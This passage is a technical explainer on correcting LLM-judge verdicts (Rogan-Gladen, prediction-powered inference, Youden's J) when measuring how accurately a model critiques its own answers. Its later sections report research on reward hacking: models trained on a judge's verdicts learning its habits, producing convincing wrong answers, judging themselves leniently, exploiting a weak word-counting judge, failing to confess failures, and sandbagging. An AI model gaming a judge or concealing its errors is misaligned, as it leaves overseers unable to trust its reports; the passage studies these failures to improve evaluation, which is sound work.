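The correction is small because the reference model's 22 mistakes in one direction nearly cancel its 16 in the other, but how closely they cancel depends on the true accuracy of the self-critiques. With these error rates, the raw share equals the true accuracy only when the self-critiques are 85.7% accurate. It is too low above that point and too high below it, so it makes the models with the worst self-critiques look better than they are. For example, if the self-critiques were only 60% accurate, the reference model would endorse 69% of them.

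### The margin of error

The raw 88% has a margin of about 3 points. The corrected figure has a much wider one, because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. With *n* self-critiques, *m*₁ labelled correct ones and *m*₀ labelled wrong ones, the variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

The first term (0.00021 in the example) comes from the sample of self-critiques, the second (0.00005) from the estimate of specificity and the third (0.00076) from the estimate of sensitivity. Dividing their sum by 0.65² gives a variance of 0.0024, so the margin is 1.96 × √0.0024, or about 10 points.

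About three quarters of the variance comes from the sensitivity, even though the reference model is much better at endorsing correct self-critiques than at rejecting wrong ones. Most of the self-critiques are correct, so a small error in the sensitivity affects many items. Collecting more verdicts from the reference model would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of error of 8.6 points.

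For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues recommend adjusting the interval. Before applying the formula, they add one success and one failure to each of the two calibration counts, and about two of each to the count of endorsements. They also shift the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 81% to 100%. In their simulations with 1,000 items and 200 labels, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw share almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel.

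A wide interval can leave a study inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction with 48 labelled items per condition. The interval for the corrected difference between conditions included zero, and the paper concludes that a calibration set this size can't support a precise headline figure.

### Dividing the labels between correct and wrong items

If the researcher can choose which items go into the calibration set, an even split is usually not the best one. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, the interval is shortest if

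*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)].

The first factor assigns more labels to the more common kind of item, and the second assigns more to the kind on which the reference model makes more mistakes. In the example, the ratio is 0.136 × √6, or about one third, so 100 labels should cover 75 correct self-critiques and 25 wrong ones. This lowers the margin from 9.6 to 8.6 points. The rule depends on the same error rates that the labels are used to estimate, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten items of each kind.

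People have to label self-critiques to find out which ones are wrong. If 10.8% are wrong, they would have to label about 230 random self-critiques to find 25 wrong ones. Those 230 labels would be enough to estimate the accuracy to within 4 points without a reference model. The correction therefore makes most sense when the labelled set already exists, or when an answer key makes the wrong items easy to find.

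Lee and colleagues examine when the correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. Even with unlimited verdicts, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is worth using only if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. At 0.95, the range widens to 6–94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

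The case for the correction is stronger when one set of labels can be used to correct many verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these results to correct the rate of similarity across 65,704 pairs to (*p* − 0.032) / 0.840, where *p* is the share that GPT-5.4 judged similar. Its intervals account for uncertainty from the calibration counts and for pairs that come from the same paper. However, the calibration set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for those pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

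### Where the correction breaks down

The corrected accuracy is negative if *p* is less than 1 − *q*₀ and above 100% if *p* is greater than *q*₁. With the error rates in the example, an endorsement rate of 96% would give a corrected accuracy of 101.5%. An impossible result like this can arise by chance, but it can also mean that the calibration items differ from the rest.

Corrected rates are more likely to fall below zero when there are too few human labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that models recommended were in a catalogue. For one dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced people to agree with it.

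The correction also fails if the judge never reports a fault. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected number of defects is then zero or less, whatever the judge's specificity. A reference model that accepts every answer would also give no information about how many were wrong.

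### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from a random sample of the items under assessment instead of separate groups of correct and wrong ones. People label the sample, and the researcher calculates the average gap between their labels and the reference model's verdicts. Adding this gap to the average verdict on the remaining items gives the estimate:

estimate = average verdict on unlabelled items + average of (label − verdict) on labelled items.

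Suppose people label 100 of the 500 self-critiques, chosen at random, and find 89 correct and 11 wrong. The reference model endorsed 85 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones, or 88 in total. That is one fewer than the number correct, so the average gap is +1 percentage point. If the model also endorsed 88% of the other 400, the estimated share of correct self-critiques is 88% + 1%, or 89%.

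A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the verdicts count. Its estimate is

average label + *λ* × (average verdict on unlabelled items − average verdict on labelled items).

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 gives one that does not use the reference model. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, and here it is about 0.5. The table compares the methods, with about 100 labels for each method that uses human labels.

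| Method | Human labels | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | none | 88% | 2.8 points, ignoring the reference model's errors |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50 correct, 50 wrong | 89.2% | 9.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 75 correct, 25 wrong | 89.2% | 8.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 100 at random | 89% | 6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 100 at random | 89% | 6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 100 at random | 89% | 5.0 points |

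The original method gains nothing over the human labels alone in this example. PPI++ gains about as much as 50 extra labels would.

Rogan-Gladen requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the labelled items as on the rest, but the share of correct items can differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the average gap to be the same, and that gap changes whenever the share of correct items does. On the balanced set of 50 correct and 50 wrong self-critiques, the reference model would endorse 62.5% when only 50% were correct. Adding that gap of −12.5 points to 88% would give 75.5%, which is badly wrong. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels for each weaker model assessed.

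The sample must be random, but not every item needs the same chance of selection. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, has a model rate every item and people rate a subsample. She recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of item where the model's ratings predict them poorly. The estimate can correct for this uneven sampling because the researcher set the selection probabilities. If earlier labels influence which items people label next, the usual confidence intervals may be invalid. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides a method for that case. It also proves that some human labelling is always needed, however good the judge is.

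### Youden's J and borrowed calibration

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is *Youden's J*, the difference between how often the reference model endorses correct self-critiques and how often it endorses wrong ones. In the example, *J* is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses *J* as a warning sign. If the self-critiques become 10 points more accurate, the endorsement rate rises by only 10 × *J* points, or 6.5 in the example. The correction reverses this shrinkage by dividing by *J*, which also enlarges any error in the endorsement rate. A 1-point error becomes 1.5 points when *J* is 0.65 and 10 points when *J* is 0.1. PPI++ is less sensitive to a small *J* because its best *λ* approaches zero as *J* does, so it relies more on the human labels.

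A low *J* is especially dangerous when researchers calibrate the judge on one model and apply the result to another. This is tempting because it saves labels, and the Rogan-Gladen formula permits it if the judge treats both models' correct and wrong answers alike. Fiedler tested this on the biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows the results for one of them, Mistral Large. (The corrected figures are medians from resampling, so the differences don't subtract exactly.)

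| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, both calibrated on Qwen | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each calibrated on itself | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, each calibrated on itself | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and the borrowed calibration nearly tripled Qwen's apparent lead. The 95% interval for the calibrated gap ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Qwen was better.

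The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's figures to Gemma meant treating all the extra rejections as evidence of wrong answers. Calibrating on Gemma's own answers removed the false confidence, but because *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the correct direction, but its interval of 6 to 24 points did not contain the true difference.

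Part of the trouble may have come from the judges' instructions. The judges were told to approve only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but the labels recorded only whether the final letter was right. A judge that rejected a correct letter because of poor reasoning would therefore be marked wrong. If Gemma gave correct letters after poor reasoning more often than Qwen did, the judge would seem unfair to Gemma. The same problem can arise with self-critiques if the labellers and the reference model apply different standards.

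Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model, with an interval, and also reporting the difference between the two estimates. A difference far from zero rules out shared calibration, but shared calibration can still mislead when the difference is near zero. On the mathematics questions, for example, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but with shared calibration, Gemma appeared 9 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero.

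Another way to reduce the error from a small calibration set is to rule out implausible error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, by finding the combination that makes the observed labels and verdicts most likely. They restrict the judge's error rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled data. This introduces a little bias but makes the estimate less variable. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when they also grouped the items by the judge's confidence. These figures correspond to reductions in the typical error of up to about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

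### How many labels a reference model can save

The result can need correction even when the reference model agrees with human labellers at a high rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge matches the true labels on a share *r* of items, its estimate of a model's accuracy can still be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. A judge that is right on 90% of items overestimates accuracy by 10 points if it wrongly endorses all the answers it misjudges, and underestimates it by 10 points if it wrongly rejects them all. Two weaker models would have to differ by more than 20 points before this judge was guaranteed to rank them correctly.

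With correction, how much the judge helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between its verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using a random sample of *n* labels can give a more precise estimate than *n* / (1 − *ρ*²) labels would alone. In the example with 100 random labels, *ρ*² is 0.43, so even with unlimited verdicts, the estimate would be at most as precise as one from 176 labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, and considers it too poor below 0.2. His software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

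Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose 10 of 100 self-critiques are wrong, so such a judge makes at least 10 errors. Endorsing all 100 would produce 10 errors and no information. To catch any wrong self-critiques, the judge must reject at least as many correct ones. At best, it catches all 10 and wrongly rejects 10 others, so its endorsements are reliable but only half its rejections are right. In this case, *ρ*² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As wrong self-critiques become rarer, this best-case value approaches 2.

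Larger savings are possible if the judge is much more accurate than the model it evaluates. If it makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes, the limit rises to 2/*ε*, so a judge with a quarter of the mistakes could in theory save up to seven eighths of the labels. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. With a judge, each human label was worth less than two labels used alone, except when the leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. For that model, their charts show a gain of between two- and about fourfold, or at most about fivefold when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

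A strong judge did not always save half the human labels, even when it judged a much weaker model. A check on self-critique pairs models in this way, which seems to be the favourable case. On TruthfulQA, the strongest model tested saved fewer than half the labels even when it judged Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved fewer than half for all six chatbots, including some very weak ones.

How many human labels the reference model saves also depends on how its accuracy compares with the accuracy of the self-critiques, not of the weaker model's answers. Suppose the reference model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. If the self-critiques are 60% accurate, each human label is worth up to 5.1 labels used without the reference model. If they are 90% accurate, it is worth up to 2.5, and at 98%, only 1.3. The reference model saves the most labels when the self-critiques are poor, but to confirm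 that they are very good, researchers need nearly as many labels as they would without it.

### Correcting the share of errors caught

The methods so far estimate how accurate the self-critiques are overall. To estimate how many of its own errors the weaker model catches, the researcher has to correct the result separately for the answers it accepted and the answers it rejected.

For example, suppose the weaker model accepts 400 answers and rejects 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that the reference model never rejects a correct answer. If the reference model rejects 16 of the accepted answers and 72 of the rejected ones, the weaker model seems to have caught 72 of 88 errors, or 82%.

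Suppose people label a random sample from each group. They find that the reference model rejects 90% of the wrong answers that the weaker model rejected, but only 40% of the wrong answers that the weaker model accepted, because the two models tend to overlook the same errors. The true number of errors is then 72 / 0.9 = 80 in the rejected group and 16 / 0.4 = 40 in the accepted group, so the weaker model caught 80 of 120 errors, or 67%.

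Using one specificity for all the answers would have left the share uncorrected at 82%, because it would have scaled both groups up by the same factor. The most valuable labels are therefore those for answers that both models accepted. They are also the most tedious to collect, because most of these answers are correct.

### When no person can label the items

Researchers can sometimes get trusted labels without human markers, but each substitute covers only some of the items or some kinds of error.

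**Programmatic tests** suit answers that a computer can check. It can run a program on test cases, substitute a solution into an equation, or try every small case of a claim about whole numbers. A researcher can also build a question from a known answer, for instance by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. If a test shows that an answer is wrong, a self-critique that accepted it is wrong too.

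Passing a test is weaker evidence because the test may miss a bug. Suppose 5 of 100 programs that pass have a bug, and the reference model rejects 4 of them. The calibration would count these 4 correct rejections as mistakes and underestimate the sensitivity. More thorough tests reduce this problem, and reading a few of the rejected programs shows how common it is.

**Machine-checked proofs** give much more certain labels. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but that is usually much easier than checking the proof. A formal proof of the weaker model's conclusion shows that the conclusion is true, but it doesn't show that the model's argument was sound unless it formalises that argument step by step. A failed attempt to formalise an argument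 doesn't prove that the argument was wrong. To label a conclusion as wrong, the researcher needs a counterexample or a formal proof that it is false.

**Planted errors** provide wrong answers when natural ones are hard to identify. The researcher takes an answer known to be correct, changes a sign or removes a necessary condition, and confirms that the change makes the answer wrong. The share of these answers that the reference model rejects is its specificity for planted errors. Its specificity for the weaker model's own errors is probably lower, because planted errors are often easier to spot. Planted errors are most useful as a screening test, because a reference model that misses them will probably miss subtler ones too.

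**Labels on easier items** are often the only ones people can supply. The researcher measures the reference model's sensitivity and specificity on these items, then applies them to harder ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the share of correct self-critiques is different among the harder items, but not if the reference model's error rates are different. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's error rates may vary with features such as an answer's length or style, and suggest measuring them separately for each group. Difficulty is likely to matter even more, because judges are less accurate on questions they can't answer themselves.

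Grouping the easier items by difficulty can show whether the error rates change as items get harder. If specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.70 over three levels, assuming 0.70 for a fourth would be unwise. The researcher can instead calculate the result for a range of specificities. This table does so for the original example, with 88% of self-critiques endorsed and a sensitivity of 0.95.

| Specificity on the hard items | Corrected accuracy |
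|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.8% |
| 0.70 | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 84.4% |
| 0.30 | 72.0% |

As the specificity falls, the estimate falls slowly at first and then quickly, because *J* also shrinks. If the conclusion holds for every plausible specificity, the missing labels matter little. If it holds only when the specificity is above 0.50, the report should state that condition beside the estimate.

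## When the weaker model has been trained to match a judge

An agreement rate is easiest to interpret when the reference model had no part in training the weaker model. If developers reward a model for giving the same verdicts as a judge, it will agree with that judge more often. This may be because it has learned to recognise its own faults, many of which the judge also recognises, or because it has learned the judge's habits, such as a preference for long proofs. Training probably teaches some of both, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much of each.

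If a model learns to match a 90% accurate judge every time, its self-critiques will also be 90% accurate. That is an improvement if they were 75% accurate before, but a decline if they were 95% accurate, even though agreement with the judge rises to 100% in both cases.

This assumes the judge stays 90% accurate. If training also rewards answers the judge accepts, the answers will change, and the judge may be much worse at marking the new ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed, using a model's verdicts as the reward and no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at 20%. Of every 100 answers, 80 were wrong, so the judge accepted at least 52 wrong answers before training and at least 74 afterwards. A specificity measured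 before training would have been too high for the later answers.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a model that both writes and judges the answers can earn more reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently. Without safeguards against lenient judging, 400 steps of training lowered a model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by about 19 points.

### Predicting a judge's grades

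In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) had models predict, before answering a question, how a judge would grade their answer. The aim was to let a small model on a phone answer the questions it could handle and pass the rest to a larger one. The questions came from five datasets: MedQA (medical diagnosis), LongFact (factual knowledge), AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), SciCode (scientific programming) and MMLU-Pro.

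Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers of eleven models as "great", "ok" or "bad". It was given the dataset's own answer where there was one, and it graded all the models' answers to a question together, including its own. These grades served as the ground truth, without any human labels. The rubric covered clarity, formatting and following instructions as well as correctness. A correct answer with unrequested extra text could therefore be graded "bad", and a model that predicted "great" for it would be marked wrong.

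Small models often did no better than random guessing at first. Ashley and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they added a *report card* to the prompt, listing the model's most common grade on each dataset and each MMLU-Pro subject. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on questions labelled with the grades its own answers had received.

The largest reported mean improvements are 55 percentage points with report cards and 52 with fine-tuning, both for Llama 3.2 1B and averaged over the five datasets. The table gives the mean change for each fine-tuned model.

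| Model | Report card | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |

Across all eleven models, the average gain from a report card was about 13 points.

Llama 3.2 1B may have gained so much by learning to expect bad grades. The report card it was given showed that its most common grade was "bad" on four of the five datasets. On AIME, its accuracy rose by 91 points, which fits 2 correct predictions out of 22 before fine-tuning and 8 out of 8 on the held-out problems afterwards. Replying "bad" every time could produce the second result. Ashley and colleagues compare their models with random guessing, but always predicting the dataset's most common grade would be a fairer baseline. They note that fine-tuning worked much better for the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated.

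A model that can predict it will do badly at competition mathematics can use that prediction to decide whether to pass on a question. But this is a much weaker ability than finding errors, because the model made its prediction before there was an answer to check.

Two further experiments show that predictions can follow the judge when the grading changes. In the first, GPT OSS 120B replaced Llama as the judge and graded more harshly, but report cards still generally helped. The second reversed the rubric so that poor answers earned "great". Most models still beat random guessing on most datasets, though their predictions were less accurate than with the normal rubric. Ashley and colleagues suggest that the models drew on some understanding of themselves or of how hard the questions were, but copying a report card based on the reversed grades would also beat random guessing. Either way, a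 model can learn to agree with a judge that rewards bad answers.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and then assess them. This is closer to self-critique than Ashley and colleagues' experiment, because the model judges a proof it has already written. The training had three parts:

1. **The verifier.** Experts scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal errors. The verifier learned to analyse a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.
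2. **The meta-verifier.** A verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing faults to justify it. To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
3. **The generator.** This model wrote a proof, analysed it and gave it a score. The verifier scored the proof, and the meta-verifier scored the self-analysis.

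Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the generator's score for its own proof, and *m* the meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis. If the response was in the right format, the generator's reward was

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*.

The table shows the reward in five cases, assuming that the meta-verifier gives the self-analysis full marks.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
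|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If the verifier detects the flaw, the generator earns more by admitting it than by denying it. But if the verifier misses the flaw, a generator that finds it loses 0.24. The reward therefore trains the generator to recognise flaws the verifier can detect and overlook the rest.

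The generator also can't correct the verifier's mistakes, because the verifier scores the proof without reading the self-analysis. This is the right way to measure agreement, but in training it penalises the generator for noticing something the verifier missed.

Two other choices make shared errors more likely. The generator started as a copy of the verifier, and in the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced human ones. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and if no attempt found a legitimate fault, the proof got a score of 1. If a flawed proof passed every attempt, the next verifier would have been trained to score it as perfect. Shao and colleagues say the automated labels aligned well with expert judgments, but they don't give a figure.

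The generator's self-assessment improved. Before this training, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, the researchers had it make 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and picked the attempt it had scored highest for each problem. These proofs were significantly better than its average attempt. However, the researchers measured quality by a majority vote of the same verifier that the generator had learned to match.

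The same problem affects the main result for the meta-verifier. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and its scores had been part of the verifier's training reward. The verifier's accuracy at predicting the experts' proof scores did not change.

The better evidence comes from experts who graded the final proofs for three competitions and judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved. According to Shao and colleagues, the solved problems had passed all 64 verification attempts, while on the others the generator typically identified the genuine faults. Since the experts' grades were not used in training, they are a real test of the system. But the system failed to fully solve only four problems, which gives few chances to see whether it notices its mistakes.

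Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, later trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with largely the same reward as DeepSeekMath-V2, but cut the weight on self-assessment from 0.24 to 0 and raised the weight on the proof from 0.76 to 1. They don't report whether this helped. Their system relied instead on two trained versions of the model to judge proofs, and accepted a proof only if it got full marks in all 16 judgments.

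The system competed officially at IMO 2026 and scored 30 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, as had a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, none of which NVIDIA made. The whole difference came from two problems, each of which received one point from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification.

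### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for reporting its failures. After answering, the model writes a *confession*, which lists what the instructions required, whether the answer met each requirement, and any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to hide failures.

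OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, without ground-truth labels, and tested it on datasets designed to provoke bad behaviour. The rate of false negatives, where the model broke its instructions and did not confess, averaged 4.4%. By OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, not just of the cases where the model broke its instructions. On that reading, the model failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and to 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

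In another experiment, a deliberately weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number in brackets after a sentence, even when the sentence had a different number of words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer failed answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

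This judge was not a stronger reference model, so the experiment didn't directly measure agreement with one. It does show that a model trained on a flawed judge's verdicts doesn't always learn the judge's flaws. In its confessions, the model exposed the poor counting that its answers exploited. However, the experiment had no comparison run with the same answer training but no confession training. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, as the model came to use one trick that was easy to describe.

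*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training favours honesty when honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a false denial fools the judge 50% of the time. An honest confession then earns more reward on average if the judge recognises it as true more than 50% of the time, which is likely when the model can point to specific evidence, such as a sentence with the wrong number of words. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator had no such option, because pointing out a fault could not change the verifier's score for the proof.

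But a model can only confess to a fault it knows about. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. OpenAI likewise attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deception but discouraging for self-critique, which is mostly meant to catch mistakes the model didn't notice. The 4.4% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model misses errors in, say, its own proofs.

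Critics have also objected that a confession is easy to verify only when it admits a fault, since a report of "no fault" is as hard to verify as the answer itself. When faults are subtle, training can therefore reward denial more than confession. If the judge notices an unreported fault only 5% of the time but misunderstands an honest explanation of it 20% of the time, a denial succeeds 95% of the time and a confession only 80%. The objection is sound, and the word-counting experiment doesn't answer it, because a miscount is easy to check once someone points it out.

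In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. A separate judge model was given a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and classified what the confessions said about it. Training made little difference when the behaviour had not occurred, but when it had, the trained model was more likely to admit failing to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly. Most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to avoid the consequences of a high score.

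### Testing with another judge and unused labels

To find out what the weaker model learned from training, a researcher should test it before and after training on questions that neither it nor the judge has seen. A judge from another developer should mark the answers, and the researcher should check at least a sample of them against trusted labels. In an invented example, the training judge is 80% accurate on the test questions.

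| | Before training | After learning mostly its own faults | After learning mostly the judge's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the training judge | 75% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement with another developer's judge | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Accuracy on trusted labels | 75% | 86% | 75% |

The first row can't distinguish the two outcomes. The second can only if the new judge doesn't share the old one's errors, and judges from different companies often share errors. In Zhou's study, a strict panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that some models trained on one judge's scores also got high scores from other, stronger judges by producing misleading output.

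A second judge is still worth having. Moshkov and colleagues' jury reviewed 25 proofs that their panel had accepted on practice problems, and gave 23 of them full marks. It gave one of the other two zero because the proof relied on an invalid step and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. The three versions of Nemotron had given that proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments. On the two IMO problems, however, only human graders found the error.

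The trusted labels must be new to both models. For example, the expert scores that trained DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier would be a poor test of the generator, because the generator learned to match verdicts that those scores had shaped. The labeled answers must also come from the weaker model after its training. If labels are scarce, the most valuable are again those for answers that the weaker model and both judges accepted.

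Some of this applies even if nobody trained the weaker model on the reference model's verdicts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what graders and other authorities wanted, then compared the copies' behaviour. On several tasks, later versions sided more with what they believed the grader wanted. A model with this tendency might adjust its self-critique if the prompt describes the judge, so the prompt should ask only whether the answer is correct, without mentioning the reference model, its rubric or the agreement rate.
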